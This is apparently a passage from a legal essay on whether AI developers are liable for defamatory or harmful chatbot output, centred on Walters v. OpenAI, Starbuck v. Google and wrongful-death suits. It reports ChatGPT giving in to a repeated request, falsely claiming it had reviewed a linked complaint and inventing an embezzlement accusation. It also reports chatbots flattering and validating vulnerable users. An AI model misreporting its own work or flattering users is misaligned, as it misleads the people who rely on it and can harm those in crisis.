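*Bouck* has limited authority as precedent. The judge was deciding whether the suit could proceed on the plaintiffs' allegations, and in June he dismissed it because federal securities law barred the claims. Two earlier rulings from the same federal district make a similar distinction, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) suggests that a platform may lose immunity when its AI enhances advertisements, while *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) preserved immunity for a platform that used AI to moderate posts.

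Some defendants have not tried to use Section 230. When Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit over its AI's statements about him, it argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge's opinion does not mention Section 230. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 immunity in a suit against it, which he took as partial recognition that the defense would probably fail. These choices do not suggest much confidence in the defense, though companies can have tactical reasons for leaving out an argument.

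The immunity may also be less useful than it used to be. Its main attraction is that it can end a suit before a company has spent heavily on lawyers. Cope (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to let Meta immediately appeal a denial of Section 230 immunity. A company in that court's territory may therefore have to fight a whole case before an appeals court considers whether it was immune. The case, *California v. Meta*, did not concern generated text, but the ruling reduces what a developer could expect to gain by designing its product around Section 230.

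#### A bill to remove the immunity

Congress could settle the question by statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to Axios' *First look* (2023), it would remove immunity from AI companies in civil claims and criminal prosecutions involving the use or provision of generative AI. Developers would then have no immunity to lose by using human feedback.

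But the bill's wording covers much more than chatbots. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, objects that it would expose any online service, including a social network, to liability if the conduct involved generative AI. The bill might even threaten a platform that used AI to remove harmful posts, the kind of use that *Ryan* protected.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both granting blanket immunity and denying immunity in every case. They object to blanket immunity because models write new text. Without any immunity, companies would invest more in prevention, but they would always face some liability because no method prevents every falsehood. Henderson and colleagues fear that companies could not offer the models at all if courts interpreted that liability broadly.

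### Corrections as evidence of knowledge

The argument about fault does not depend on Section 230. If annotators have flagged criminal convictions that a model invented, someone who later sues over a conviction like these can use the annotators' records as evidence of fault. A company that never checked its model's output for such errors would have no such records.

How much this matters depends on whether courts require a defendant to know that its model was likely to defame the particular plaintiff, or only that it sometimes defames people. In copyright cases, courts have required knowledge of particular infringing material. If they treat defamation the same way, a record of false accusations against other people would not prove that the company knew the one about the plaintiff was false.

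A complaint from the plaintiff would be much stronger evidence, because it names the person, identifies the statement and may explain why the statement is wrong. The same details make the complaint especially useful for correcting the model, so developers have an incentive to avoid collecting feedback that would help them fix it.

But knowing about a false statement is most damaging to a company that does nothing about it. Henderson and colleagues think a company may be liable if it knows that its software regularly produces a particular false statement and doesn't try to fix the problem. Adams likewise accepted that ignoring Starbuck's notices could support a finding of actual malice. Those notices reached Google through social media posts and letters, so Google could not have avoided them by collecting less feedback from annotators.

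The doctrine of willful blindness also limits how far deliberate ignorance can protect a developer. Under this doctrine, a court can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If courts applied the doctrine broadly, or accepted general knowledge as enough, a developer would gain little by avoiding human feedback, since every developer knows that models fabricate. In *Bouck*, Meta made a related argument, that software and no human had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to rely on that software and could not plead ignorance because of it.

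Ignorance of false output is a poor defense in a negligence case, because a private plaintiff can argue that a reasonable company would have checked for it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that companies may still invest in prevention because it could count as "reasonable care." A company can also use the records that show it knew about invented convictions as evidence that it tried to stop them.

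The earlier example gives a rough way to weigh these effects. Without immunity, a company that faces 100 suits with a 10 percent chance of losing each expects to lose ten. If feedback reduces the suits to 40, the company expects to lose fewer than ten unless the records raise the chance of losing each one to 25 percent or more. In a negligence case, good records might well lower that chance.

Public figures have a much smaller chance of winning because they must prove actual malice, so a modest change in the evidence can matter more. If the number of suits falls from 100 to 40 but the records raise the chance of losing each one from 1 percent to 4 percent, expected losses rise from 1 case to 1.6. These probabilities are invented, and companies also care about legal fees and bad publicity, which fall with the number of suits. But the example shows that the discouragement would be greatest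 in cases where a plaintiff has almost no chance without proof of what the company knew.

Feedback can also create liability by making a model worse. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that tells its annotators to reward responsive and helpful answers, with no exception for criminal requests. By following these instructions, the annotators train the model to give better advice on committing crimes. Because the annotators work for the company, a court might find that the company knowingly helped with the crimes. Henderson and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. Such liability would discourage careless instructions, not efforts to correct false statements.

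### The proposed reading of Section 230(c)(2)

Henderson and colleagues look for a remedy in Section 230(c)(2), a less familiar provision that protects online services from civil liability for removing or restricting in good faith material they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable." Unlike Section 230's main immunity, this protection does not depend on who created the material.

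Henderson and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of Section 230. Before it was passed, a service could get into legal trouble because it had tried to filter content, and Congress wanted to encourage filtering. If defamation law now punishes a developer for using human feedback against false speech, it recreates the problem Congress set out to solve. They therefore read the statute's phrase "otherwise objectionable" to include false and defamatory statements, and argue that a good-faith effort to remove such statements should not make a developer liable if it would not otherwise be.

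The protection would be narrow. If a company's annotators flagged false accusations and the company retrained its model, a plaintiff could not use that effort as a basis for liability when the model still made a false accusation. The protection would not apply if the company read the flags and did nothing. The company would also remain liable if its design was negligent for some other reason.

The statute's wording is an awkward fit for this use. Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh argue that "otherwise objectionable" covers only the kinds of speech the law could already regulate on electronic media. Henderson and colleagues reply that the phrase contains no such limit, and that defamation would qualify even if it did.

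Henderson and colleagues concede that the provision's wording about removal poses a harder problem. A system that quotes other people's pages and leaves out objectionable passages restricts access to existing material, so the provision might cover it. But feedback training usually changes the probability of sentences that nobody has written yet. They admit that the provision would not obviously cover a model whose messages the company had written by hand, and they expect courts to stop short of applying it to every generative model.

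A defamed person also sues over the statement the model produced, not over anything the company removed. Protecting the removal does not clearly prevent a court from considering what the company learned while doing it. Courts could read the provision broadly enough to cover that evidence, but they might then extend it further. Henderson and colleagues note that courts already tend to interpret subsection (c)(2) generously to avoid expensive litigation. If courts treated any amount of feedback training as an attempt to clean up objectionable content, they would give developers something close to the blanket immunity that Henderson and colleagues reject. Congress could avoid this by writing a new provision that limits the use of good-faith corrections as evidence of fault.

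### Whether developers have cut back

The conundrum is still a prediction about how companies will respond to legal risk. Henderson and colleagues base it on statutes and court decisions, and they name no developer that reduced its use of human feedback for legal reasons. Anthropic and Google still reported using human preference data in 2026.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep using human feedback. A base model makes a poor assistant, and customers complain about false answers whether or not anyone can sue. These reasons probably outweigh a legal risk that no court has clearly confirmed.

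A smaller effect would be hard to detect because developers disclose little about their feedback. A cautious legal department could keep the training program but advise staff to record fewer details about individual errors, and the company's public reports would look the same.

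## How have courts treated a developer's efforts to prevent errors?

OpenAI's efforts to reduce fabrication helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, though it would probably have won without them. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has survived its first test, partly because he says that he told the company about its AI's false statements and that it did nothing. Other plaintiffs blame deaths and psychological injuries on the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

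### The conversation behind Walters's suit

Frederick Riehl, the journalist who asked ChatGPT about the gun-rights lawsuit, sat on the board of the foundation that had filed it. He had read a press release about the suit and had a copy of the complaint. According to OpenAI's brief, he first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link to the complaint.

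ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, which was true of the version he was using. Riehl sent the link again without comment. This time ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. After he sent the link a third time, it named Walters. Walters pointed out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that ChatGPT also produced the complete text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

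The model correctly declined to answer when Riehl first gave it the link, but it answered as soon as he repeated his request. Other assistants have abandoned correct answers under similarly mild pressure from users. A developer can train against this failure, for example by having annotators compare answers to a user who insists.

Riehl knew that the foundation had sued Washington's attorney general and that Walters had never been its treasurer. He still searched online for accusations against Walters, and he testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit in files closed to the public. Within about 90 minutes he was sure the accusation was false, and he never published it.

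### What the judge heard about training

OpenAI's evidence came from an expert witness, Jules White, who wrote that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination in ChatGPT" and listed RLHF among the steps it had taken. He added that no developer could predict and prevent every error, and that it was not technically feasible to monitor the accuracy of answers as a model generates them.

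OpenAI's brief mentions RLHF in only one sentence. It does not explain what the company told its annotators to reward, how often they caught false statements about people, or how much fabrication fell as a result. An expert for Walters could have asked about all of this. The expert could also have disputed White's point about monitoring, since Henderson and colleagues had already described automated checks that run before the user sees an answer.

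Walters offered no expert and, as Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* (2025), no documents or testimony showing that OpenAI had been careless. Judge Tracie Cason therefore had only White's account of how OpenAI worked. In the passages of her order that Goldman quotes, she credits the company's "great lengths" and "substantial efforts" in general terms and does not single out RLHF. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), likewise describes a general finding about training and refinement, and quotes her conclusion that OpenAI "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken output."

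Her finding concerns OpenAI's effort and does not establish how well the training worked. White's sentence about RLHF would be equally accurate whether a company's training had barely reduced fabrication or had cut its model's false statements in half.

### Three separate reasons to rule for OpenAI

Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. Each was enough to end the case, as both Lambert and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explain. On the second ground, fault, the judge considered both negligence and actual malice.

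| Ground | Main reasons | Role of OpenAI's training |
|---|---|---|
| The answer did not state actual facts | Warnings, the model's stated limits, Riehl's disbelief | None |
| No negligence | Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done | Further support |
| No actual malice | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this answer was probably false | Further support, along with the warnings |
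| No damages | Walters admitted he had suffered no harm | None |

The first ground rests on Georgia law, under which a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. OpenAI warned users about errors when they signed up, in its terms of use, and in a line under the text box. Riehl had also received messages from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, well before the foundation sued. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Riehl himself did not believe it.

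A company that showed users the same warnings but trained its model poorly could have relied on this ground too. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot." Defamation law would then give developers a reason to write warnings but very little reason to pay for better training.

Walters objected that libel law would look very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were a defense. He compared ChatGPT to a neighborhood gossip who admits to not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. The comparison would be more persuasive in a case where the user believed the chatbot. Riehl could check ChatGPT's answer against the real complaint, but most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have nothing to check the answer against.

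The ground concerning damages had even less to do with training. Walters testified that the answer had not harmed him, and he told friends about the "massive publicity" his lawsuit had brought. Georgia law normally presumes some harm from a false accusation of a crime, but the judge held that Walters's testimony rebutted the presumption. Walters could not recover punitive damages because, among other reasons, he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

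#### Who sets the standard of care

To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. He argued that a jury should decide whether OpenAI was negligent. His brief also asserted that OpenAI had not denied negligence, although a section of OpenAI's brief denied it. The judge found that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or of how OpenAI fell short. That was enough to defeat the negligence claim, and White's testimony further strengthened OpenAI's position.

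Georgia courts measure a publisher's care largely by the customs of its profession, usually with an expert's help. Goldman thinks this approach is difficult to apply to AI because OpenAI is so prominent that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller company without its resources may not. He also expects expensive disputes over which companies belong to the industry and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer method that works better than the usual one.

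That last dispute could matter a great deal for feedback training. In the experiments on short factual questions, models trained to abstain rather than answer wrongly made far fewer false statements than models given additional ordinary RLHF. If most companies used ordinary RLHF, a court that looked only at custom would treat them all as careful. A plaintiff with an expert could argue that a reasonable company would have rewarded abstention over wrong answers, especially for questions about crimes. Nobody made that argument for Walters, so the court did not reject it.

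The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and to put as much as they can into research and training that reduce errors. The ruling also gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them, because a newspaper that repeats a fabricated accusation is easier to sue than the developer. The negligence ruling supports the point about training, but a developer that expects to win on the first ground because of its warnings gains little more in court by training its model well.

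### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

The judge also ruled that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had argued that no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation existed until ChatGPT invented one. He cited Georgia authority that a defendant cannot make a plaintiff a public figure by creating the controversy. OpenAI defined the controversy much more broadly, as the advocacy work of gun-rights organizations.

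The choice between these definitions will often arise when a model fabricates an accusation, since the accusation is usually unrelated to what the person is known for. Under the broad definition, more plaintiffs have to prove actual malice. They can lose even if the developer trained the model carelessly, because carelessness is not actual malice.

Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings were evidence of actual malice. The company constantly told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he trusted the chatbot's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." Walters argued that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading false information.

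According to AEI, Cason ruled that Walters had to show that someone at OpenAI could have known the answer Riehl received was likely to be wrong, and he had no such evidence. Knowing that a model makes mistakes was not enough to meet this requirement.

Judge Cason's reasoning partly addresses the worry that annotators' records will be used against the company that collects them. Records showing that the model had invented crimes involving other people would not show that anyone knew its answer about Walters was probably false. But the records could still matter in a negligence case, and a Georgia trial judge's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

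Goldman reads the order as implying that steps against fabrication rule out actual malice. That would be a valuable protection for developers that train their models, but the order can be read more narrowly. Nobody had told OpenAI about the false accusation before Walters sued, so the judge did not have to decide whether a company with a good training program could ignore a specific complaint. Lambert lists the effect of notifying the developer among the questions the case left open, along with what happens when many people receive a false answer or when a reader believes it.

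### What changes when the company has notice

Starbuck's complaint against Google includes several facts missing from Walters's case. He says he first contacted the company in December 2023, after its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department later received two letters from him, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025.

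Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that he dates from August 14 to October 17, 2025, all after the letters. Many accused him of sexual assault or harassment, four said he was at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and the last said he shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that Google's AI fabricated sources for its claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's request to dismiss the suit. Courts can treat a refusal to correct a known or suspected error as evidence of actual malice. Adams said one way Starbuck might prove actual malice is to show that the letters identified the same false statements as his complaint and reached the people at Google responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but chose not to while the statements continued.

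If Starbuck proves all of this, a general training program would be a weak defense. Evidence like White's shows that a company tried to make errors rarer across millions of conversations, but not what it did after someone identified a particular error. Records of later corrections would help Google more. If its engineers had read the letters, added questions about Starbuck to the model's training and tested the result, the later statements would look like a failed attempt to fix the problem rather than indifference to it.

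#### Gaps that the evidence would have to fill

Starbuck did not attach the letters to his complaint, and Adams did not know which statements they identified. Their contents could matter, because a letter about the January 6 riot would give Google notice that its AI had invented that accusation, but not obviously that the AI would later invent a shooting. A court that followed Cason's reasoning might require notice of each kind of falsehood. Another court might decide that a company should expect more fabrications about a man after receiving repeated complaints about him.

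Starbuck also dates five of the 22 statements to August 14, two days after the second letter. That is hardly enough time to retrain and test a model, though a company might be able to block certain answers with an output filter. Google has less of an excuse for the last statement, which came more than two months after the second letter.

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding authority requiring a complaint to include that explanation. The question of how to fix the problem will be harder to avoid if the case is decided on the evidence, because there may be no stored statement to remove. Google could stop its AI from discussing Starbuck at all, but users would also lose accurate information about him.

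Starbuck must also connect the knowledge to particular people. A public figure who sues an organization has to show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. OpenAI had used this rule against Walters, since no employee wrote or reviewed ChatGPT's answer. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not prove what its engineers knew. Adams would not assume that the legal department played no part in policing the AI's output, and she left the matter for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

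#### Why Walters's defeat did not help Google

Google cited Walters's case to argue that its own disclaimers ruled out both reasonable belief and actual malice. Adams declined to follow that case because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw and unrebutted expert testimony. Adams had no evidence of what Google's disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen it. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed a defamatory statement.

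The two plaintiffs also alleged different kinds of fault. Walters relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT could fabricate information. Starbuck alleged that Google had specific notice and that it had deliberately engineered its AI to defame him. He based the second claim partly on the AI's own output stating that it was biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked.

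For the time being, Adams accepted this supposed admission and the AI's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same system he accused of constant fabrication. The objection is reasonable, since a model can invent a confession or a statistic as easily as a crime. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint has to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, and Adams thought the AI's statements could be accurate.

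This stage is particularly easy for plaintiffs in Delaware, who need only show that success is possible. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a somewhat higher standard, so the same complaint might have a harder time there. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. He will also need to find people who received the statements, and his lawyer acknowledged that two unnamed people who had asked him about them could be difficult to find. The court did not find that Google was careless, that it ignored the letters, or that better training would have prevented the statements.

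### Few other rulings on care

Several other early defamation suits had produced no decision about a developer's precautions when Lambert reviewed them in October 2025. Microsoft moved Jeffery Battle's suit over Bing's summary into private arbitration. Starbuck also sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the January 6 riot, and they settled after about four months. Wolf River Electric and Google were still arguing over whether a state or federal court should hear their case. Settlements and arbitration can compensate a plaintiff, but they don't produce a public ruling that tells other developers what careful training involves.

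In 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, treating the overviews as Google's own words. If authorship is enough to make a company responsible, evidence about training matters much less than it did in Georgia. A company might still train its model carefully to avoid being sued, but it could not expect the training to excuse a false statement the model made anyway.

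### When the design is the alleged defect

In defamation cases, developers cite training as evidence of care. In several injury suits against OpenAI, plaintiffs instead object to how the company's design choices trained ChatGPT to behave. Their main complaint is often that the chatbot validated a vulnerable user when it should have challenged the user or directed them to help.

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man from Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT about his theory of faster-than-light travel. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) reports that the chatbot praised the theory as one of the "most robust" ever proposed. Irwin's suit alleges that this flattery helped push him into a psychotic episode. It was one of seven suits filed against OpenAI in one week of November 2025.

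Another complaint concerns the death of Zane Shamblin, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI accumulated extensive information about his suicidal thoughts while its chatbot kept offering validation and guidance that increased the risk. They also claim that the chatbot's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged him to rely on it instead of other people.

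The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters may be less useful here. A notice that ChatGPT can produce inaccurate information prompts users to check its facts. The Shamblin plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to warn about a different danger, psychological dependency, and that an adequate warning would have made Shamblin more skeptical, led him to seek help and prevented his death.

#### From agreeable answers to feedback training

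These complaints describe behavior that training on user approval can encourage, but agreeable answers alone do not show how a model learned to give them. A plaintiff who blamed feedback training would need evidence of what the company rewarded and how those rewards changed the model.

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and partly blamed users' ratings for the update's sycophancy. A plaintiff could use the company's account to argue that OpenAI had a less agreeable version available and replaced it. But the update was fully in service for only about three days before OpenAI began to reverse it, so someone harmed by months of conversations would have to show that similar training had affected other versions too. The company could reply that sycophancy also appears in models trained without such ratings.

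The plaintiff would also have to prove causation, meaning that the agreeable answers contributed to the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in these suits' negligence and wrongful-death claims, which will depend heavily on the facts of each case. A person in crisis may have had many other influences, and a court cannot rerun the conversations with a differently trained model to see what would have happened.

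In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide also rely on strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Evidence of a developer's effort, such as White's testimony about "great lengths," can answer a charge of carelessness, but it would not by itself defeat this claim, which concerns the safety of the product. It is uncertain whether the Raines can use this theory, because courts have usually treated software as a service, not a product.

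#### A complaint that combines notice and design

In April, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described a suit that alleges both a design defect and the kind of notice that matters in Starbuck's case. The plaintiff says that a man used ChatGPT to generate defamatory reports about her in the style of clinical assessments and sent them to her family, colleagues and professional contacts. She alleges that she gave OpenAI his name, described the reports and asked it to intervene, but that it chose not to. Her claims include negligence and defective design in how OpenAI built and released GPT-4o.

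Her allegations show why good training might not be enough to establish reasonable care. Better feedback could have made GPT-4o less likely to write a clinical report about someone it had never examined. But once OpenAI knew who was producing the reports, it could also have restricted his account, which would have been faster than retraining the model. A court could therefore find OpenAI's response to her complaint unreasonable even if it found the training reasonable.

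OpenAI must defend a federal suit that combines claims over several deaths linked to ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in AESOP Academy's *ChatGPT wrongful death lawsuit onslaught* (2026). The AESOP article also describes a new suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs and alcohol. An order to defend such a suit does not establish that the chatbot caused a death or that its training was defective.

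If these cases reach the evidence stage, the plaintiffs will probably ask for the records that Walters never used, such as the instructions to annotators, the weight given to users' ratings and the results of tests before release. Those records could support either side. Instructions to reward honest disagreement would help OpenAI, while a reward for immediate approval could help the plaintiffs. But a company could truthfully describe both as training with human feedback.

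## Should the law reward developers for using it?

When the law rewards a developer with protection from lawsuits, some of the people its model injures go uncompensated. That may be worthwhile if the training prevents a lot of harm, but it isn't if developers can get the protection with training that barely reduces false statements, or that teaches a model to please its users.

### The 2023 safe harbor

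Henderson and colleagues worry that the state-of-mind requirement may effectively exempt AI companies from liability for defamation, at least of public figures. The requirement exists to protect robust public debate, and they think that reason applies less to software, which has no state of mind. They would instead judge the system's design against standard practices and give a safe harbor to developers that follow agreed best practices.

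The proposal would help some plaintiffs and hurt others. Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google as a public figure, would no longer have to show which employees knew about the false statements. A private person already has to prove only negligence, so the safe harbor could take away a claim that would otherwise succeed. (Whether free speech law lets anyone drop the actual malice rule is a separate problem.)

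Henderson and colleagues only briefly sketch the practices. They say, for instance, that a search engine should not rely purely on generated text when it claims to identify things on the internet. The law already limits how drug companies promote drugs and how corporate insiders promote stocks, and they suggest similar limits or labels for AI on sensitive subjects. They write that the law "may want to encourage rather than discourage" human feedback in training, and they suggest encouraging or requiring particular techniques, such as RLHF, for sensitive content. They don't specify how much feedback a developer would need or what its annotators should reward. They also leave open whether courts should work out the details or an agency should write rules or certify systems before release.

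Defendants usually have to prove that they qualify for a safe harbor. Mark Walters lost his negligence claim against OpenAI because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. With a safe harbor, OpenAI might have had to show what its annotators rewarded and how its training met the standard, so the proposal could help plaintiffs in this respect.

### What reasonable care would require

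Henderson and colleagues describe their test as a modified negligence standard, so ordinary negligence is the obvious comparison. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula for reasonable care, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives 1 billion answers a year and defames someone once in every million answers. It makes 1,000 false accusations a year, which do an average of $20,000 of harm each, or $20 million in total. The company can run a feedback program that prevents 60 percent of this harm, and can then pay for further work that raises the share to 75 percent.

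| | Cost | Accusations prevented | Harm prevented | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback program | $8 million | 600 | $12 million | Yes |
| Further work | $6 million | 150 | $3 million | No |

A court has to judge each step separately. Together the two steps cost $14 million and prevent $15 million of harm, so a plaintiff's expert could make the package look reasonable, even though the second step costs $6 million and prevents only $3 million of harm.

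The result also depends heavily on the average harm. The feedback program costs about $13,000 for each accusation it prevents, and the further work costs $40,000. Reasonable care would require both if the average accusation did $50,000 of harm, and neither if it did $10,000.

Better training can raise the average harm per accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a warning from OpenAI that fabrications can become more dangerous as models become more convincing, because users rely on the models more. If the program removed 600 accusations but made the remaining 400 believable enough to do $30,000 of harm each, the remaining harm would be $12 million. The program would then prevent $8 million of harm, which equals its cost.

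Courts rarely have such clear numbers. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) concedes that liability for AI output may require judges and juries without technical training to decide which designs are feasible, but he points out that they already face similar problems in cases about drugs, cars and surgery.

#### Why custom does not settle the matter

A developer may be found careless even if it did what its competitors did. In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather reports, and hardly any tug company supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court still held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

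Custom is evidence of reasonable care in an ordinary negligence case, but a court can still find that a whole industry was careless. Some states give custom more weight in particular fields, as Georgia law did in Walters's case against OpenAI.

A safe harbor for "standard practices" could undo the lesson of *The T.J. Hooper* that an industry's common practice can fall short of reasonable care. If most developers used ordinary RLHF, it would be standard even if a better method were available. For example, the Llama model gave far fewer wrong answers after training that ranked abstention above a wrong answer than after more ordinary RLHF. Henderson and colleagues refer to both "standard practices" and "best practices," and a drafter would have to choose between them.

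### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the company in the example would still buy the $8 million program, because the program cuts its compensation payments from $20 million to $8 million. It would still skip the further work, which costs $6 million and saves $3 million. So strict liability leads to the same training as negligence, but the company rather than the victims bears the remaining $8 million of harm.

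Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* applies economic theories of liability to chatbots. These theories also consider how much of a risky activity people engage in and whether they look for new information about its risks. Strict liability encourages that search more than negligence does, because a company that pays for every error gains from finding a better way to prevent errors. Under negligence, a company that already meets the standard has less to gain, and finding a better method may raise the standard it has to meet.

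The effect on how many questions a company answers is more troubling. In the example, the harm before any training averages only two cents per answer. But questions about whether a named person has committed a crime are much riskier. If one in 10,000 answers to such questions defamed someone, the expected liability would be $2 per answer. A company that earned a few cents per answer would refuse these questions, even if a correct answer was worth $50 to a parent checking on a babysitter. The company would have to pay for all the harm its mistakes caused but would receive only a small part of the benefit of its correct answers.

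The company could also train its model to give only flattering answers about people, but this could expose it to a different kind of liability. Henderson and colleagues cite *Randi W. v. Muroc*, in which a California court found that a school district could be liable for a misleadingly favorable account of an administrator who was a sexual predator.

Negligence creates less pressure to refuse or flatter, since a company that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the remaining errors. Henderson and colleagues warn, however, that a company might respond by adding boilerplate warnings instead of improving accuracy, and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the answer.

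These comparisons assume that every victim sues and wins. In practice, many would never learn what a chatbot told a stranger. Suppose only half of victims recover their losses. Without the program, the company expects to pay $10 million. Under negligence, it still gains by spending $8 million on the program, because that ends its liability. Under strict liability, the company won't buy the program, because spending $8 million would reduce its expected payments by only $6 million, from $10 million to $4 million. This is an argument for a safe harbor, since full protection can motivate a developer even when many victims never sue. But if only a quarter of victims recovered, the company would expect to pay $5 million without the program and would have no financial reason to buy it under either rule.

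### Warnings and records

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that some fabrication is inevitable and occasionally even desirable, so defamation law should leave it "breathing space." They would require developers to warn users how common and risky fabrications are, and to keep search records for a limited time to help plaintiffs prove harm to their reputations.

A developer that met both duties would have the legal status of a distributor. In US defamation law, a distributor such as a bookstore is generally liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. Users who carelessly spread a fabricated libel would be responsible for it, like journalists who repeat a story from an unreliable source.

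The records could help plaintiffs such as Starbuck, who may struggle to find out who received a false statement. A log of the answers would show how often the model had repeated an accusation and, if the log identified users, to whom. But it would also reveal what people had asked about their neighbors and employees, so a court would have to limit access.

The warnings are a weaker protection. They may lead a user to check an answer, but they don't reduce the number of false answers. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023), Volokh argued that warnings should not defeat a libel claim. He compared them to the phrase "rumor has it," which signals doubt about an accusation but doesn't excuse someone for passing it on.

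Volokh considers the opposing view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, where he writes that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable starting point for a user's own research. That argument applies better to a lawyer who checks citations than to an employer who silently rejects a job applicant.

Distributor status would give a developer little legal reason to run the $8 million program, because the developer could owe nothing for most of the 1,000 false accusations if nobody had told it about them. A developer can't eliminate every fabrication, but it can train a model to abstain much more often when the model doesn't know the answer, so the inevitability of some errors isn't a good reason to accept such a weak incentive.

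### Notice and correction

Under Volokh's proposed "notice-and-blocking" model, a company would have a duty to act once someone told it that its software was producing a particular libel. In the interview, he suggested that the company could add a filter to stop the false statement from reaching users. If it did nothing, its knowledge might satisfy the actual malice test and expose it to punitive damages. Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator whom Bing confused with a terrorist, says he alerted Microsoft. Volokh ran the same search and found that Bing was still producing the false statement.

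Notice can't be the only protection, because it comes after the model has made the accusation. Volokh therefore also supports claims for negligent design. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares them to claims over defectively designed products. For example, a company might be negligent if it failed to add code that checks quotations and blocks invented ones. Such code would protect people who had never complained, and it doesn't require human feedback.

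Under existing law, as Volokh described it in 2023, the remedy for negligence depends on the subject of the statement. A private person defamed on a matter of public concern can recover only proven losses. On a private matter, such as an accusation of adultery, the person may also receive punitive damages and presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of a specific loss. Losses are hard to prove when the victim never learns why a job offer didn't come.

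#### When the question is reworded

Correcting a chatbot is harder than removing a web page. Suppose a man complains that a model falsely says he "was convicted of embezzlement." A filter that blocks those words would still let through "he went to prison for stealing from his employer." A broader filter that blocks all discussion of him and embezzlement would catch more versions, but it would also block a true statement that a jury acquitted him, and it might block accurate reports about someone else with the same name.

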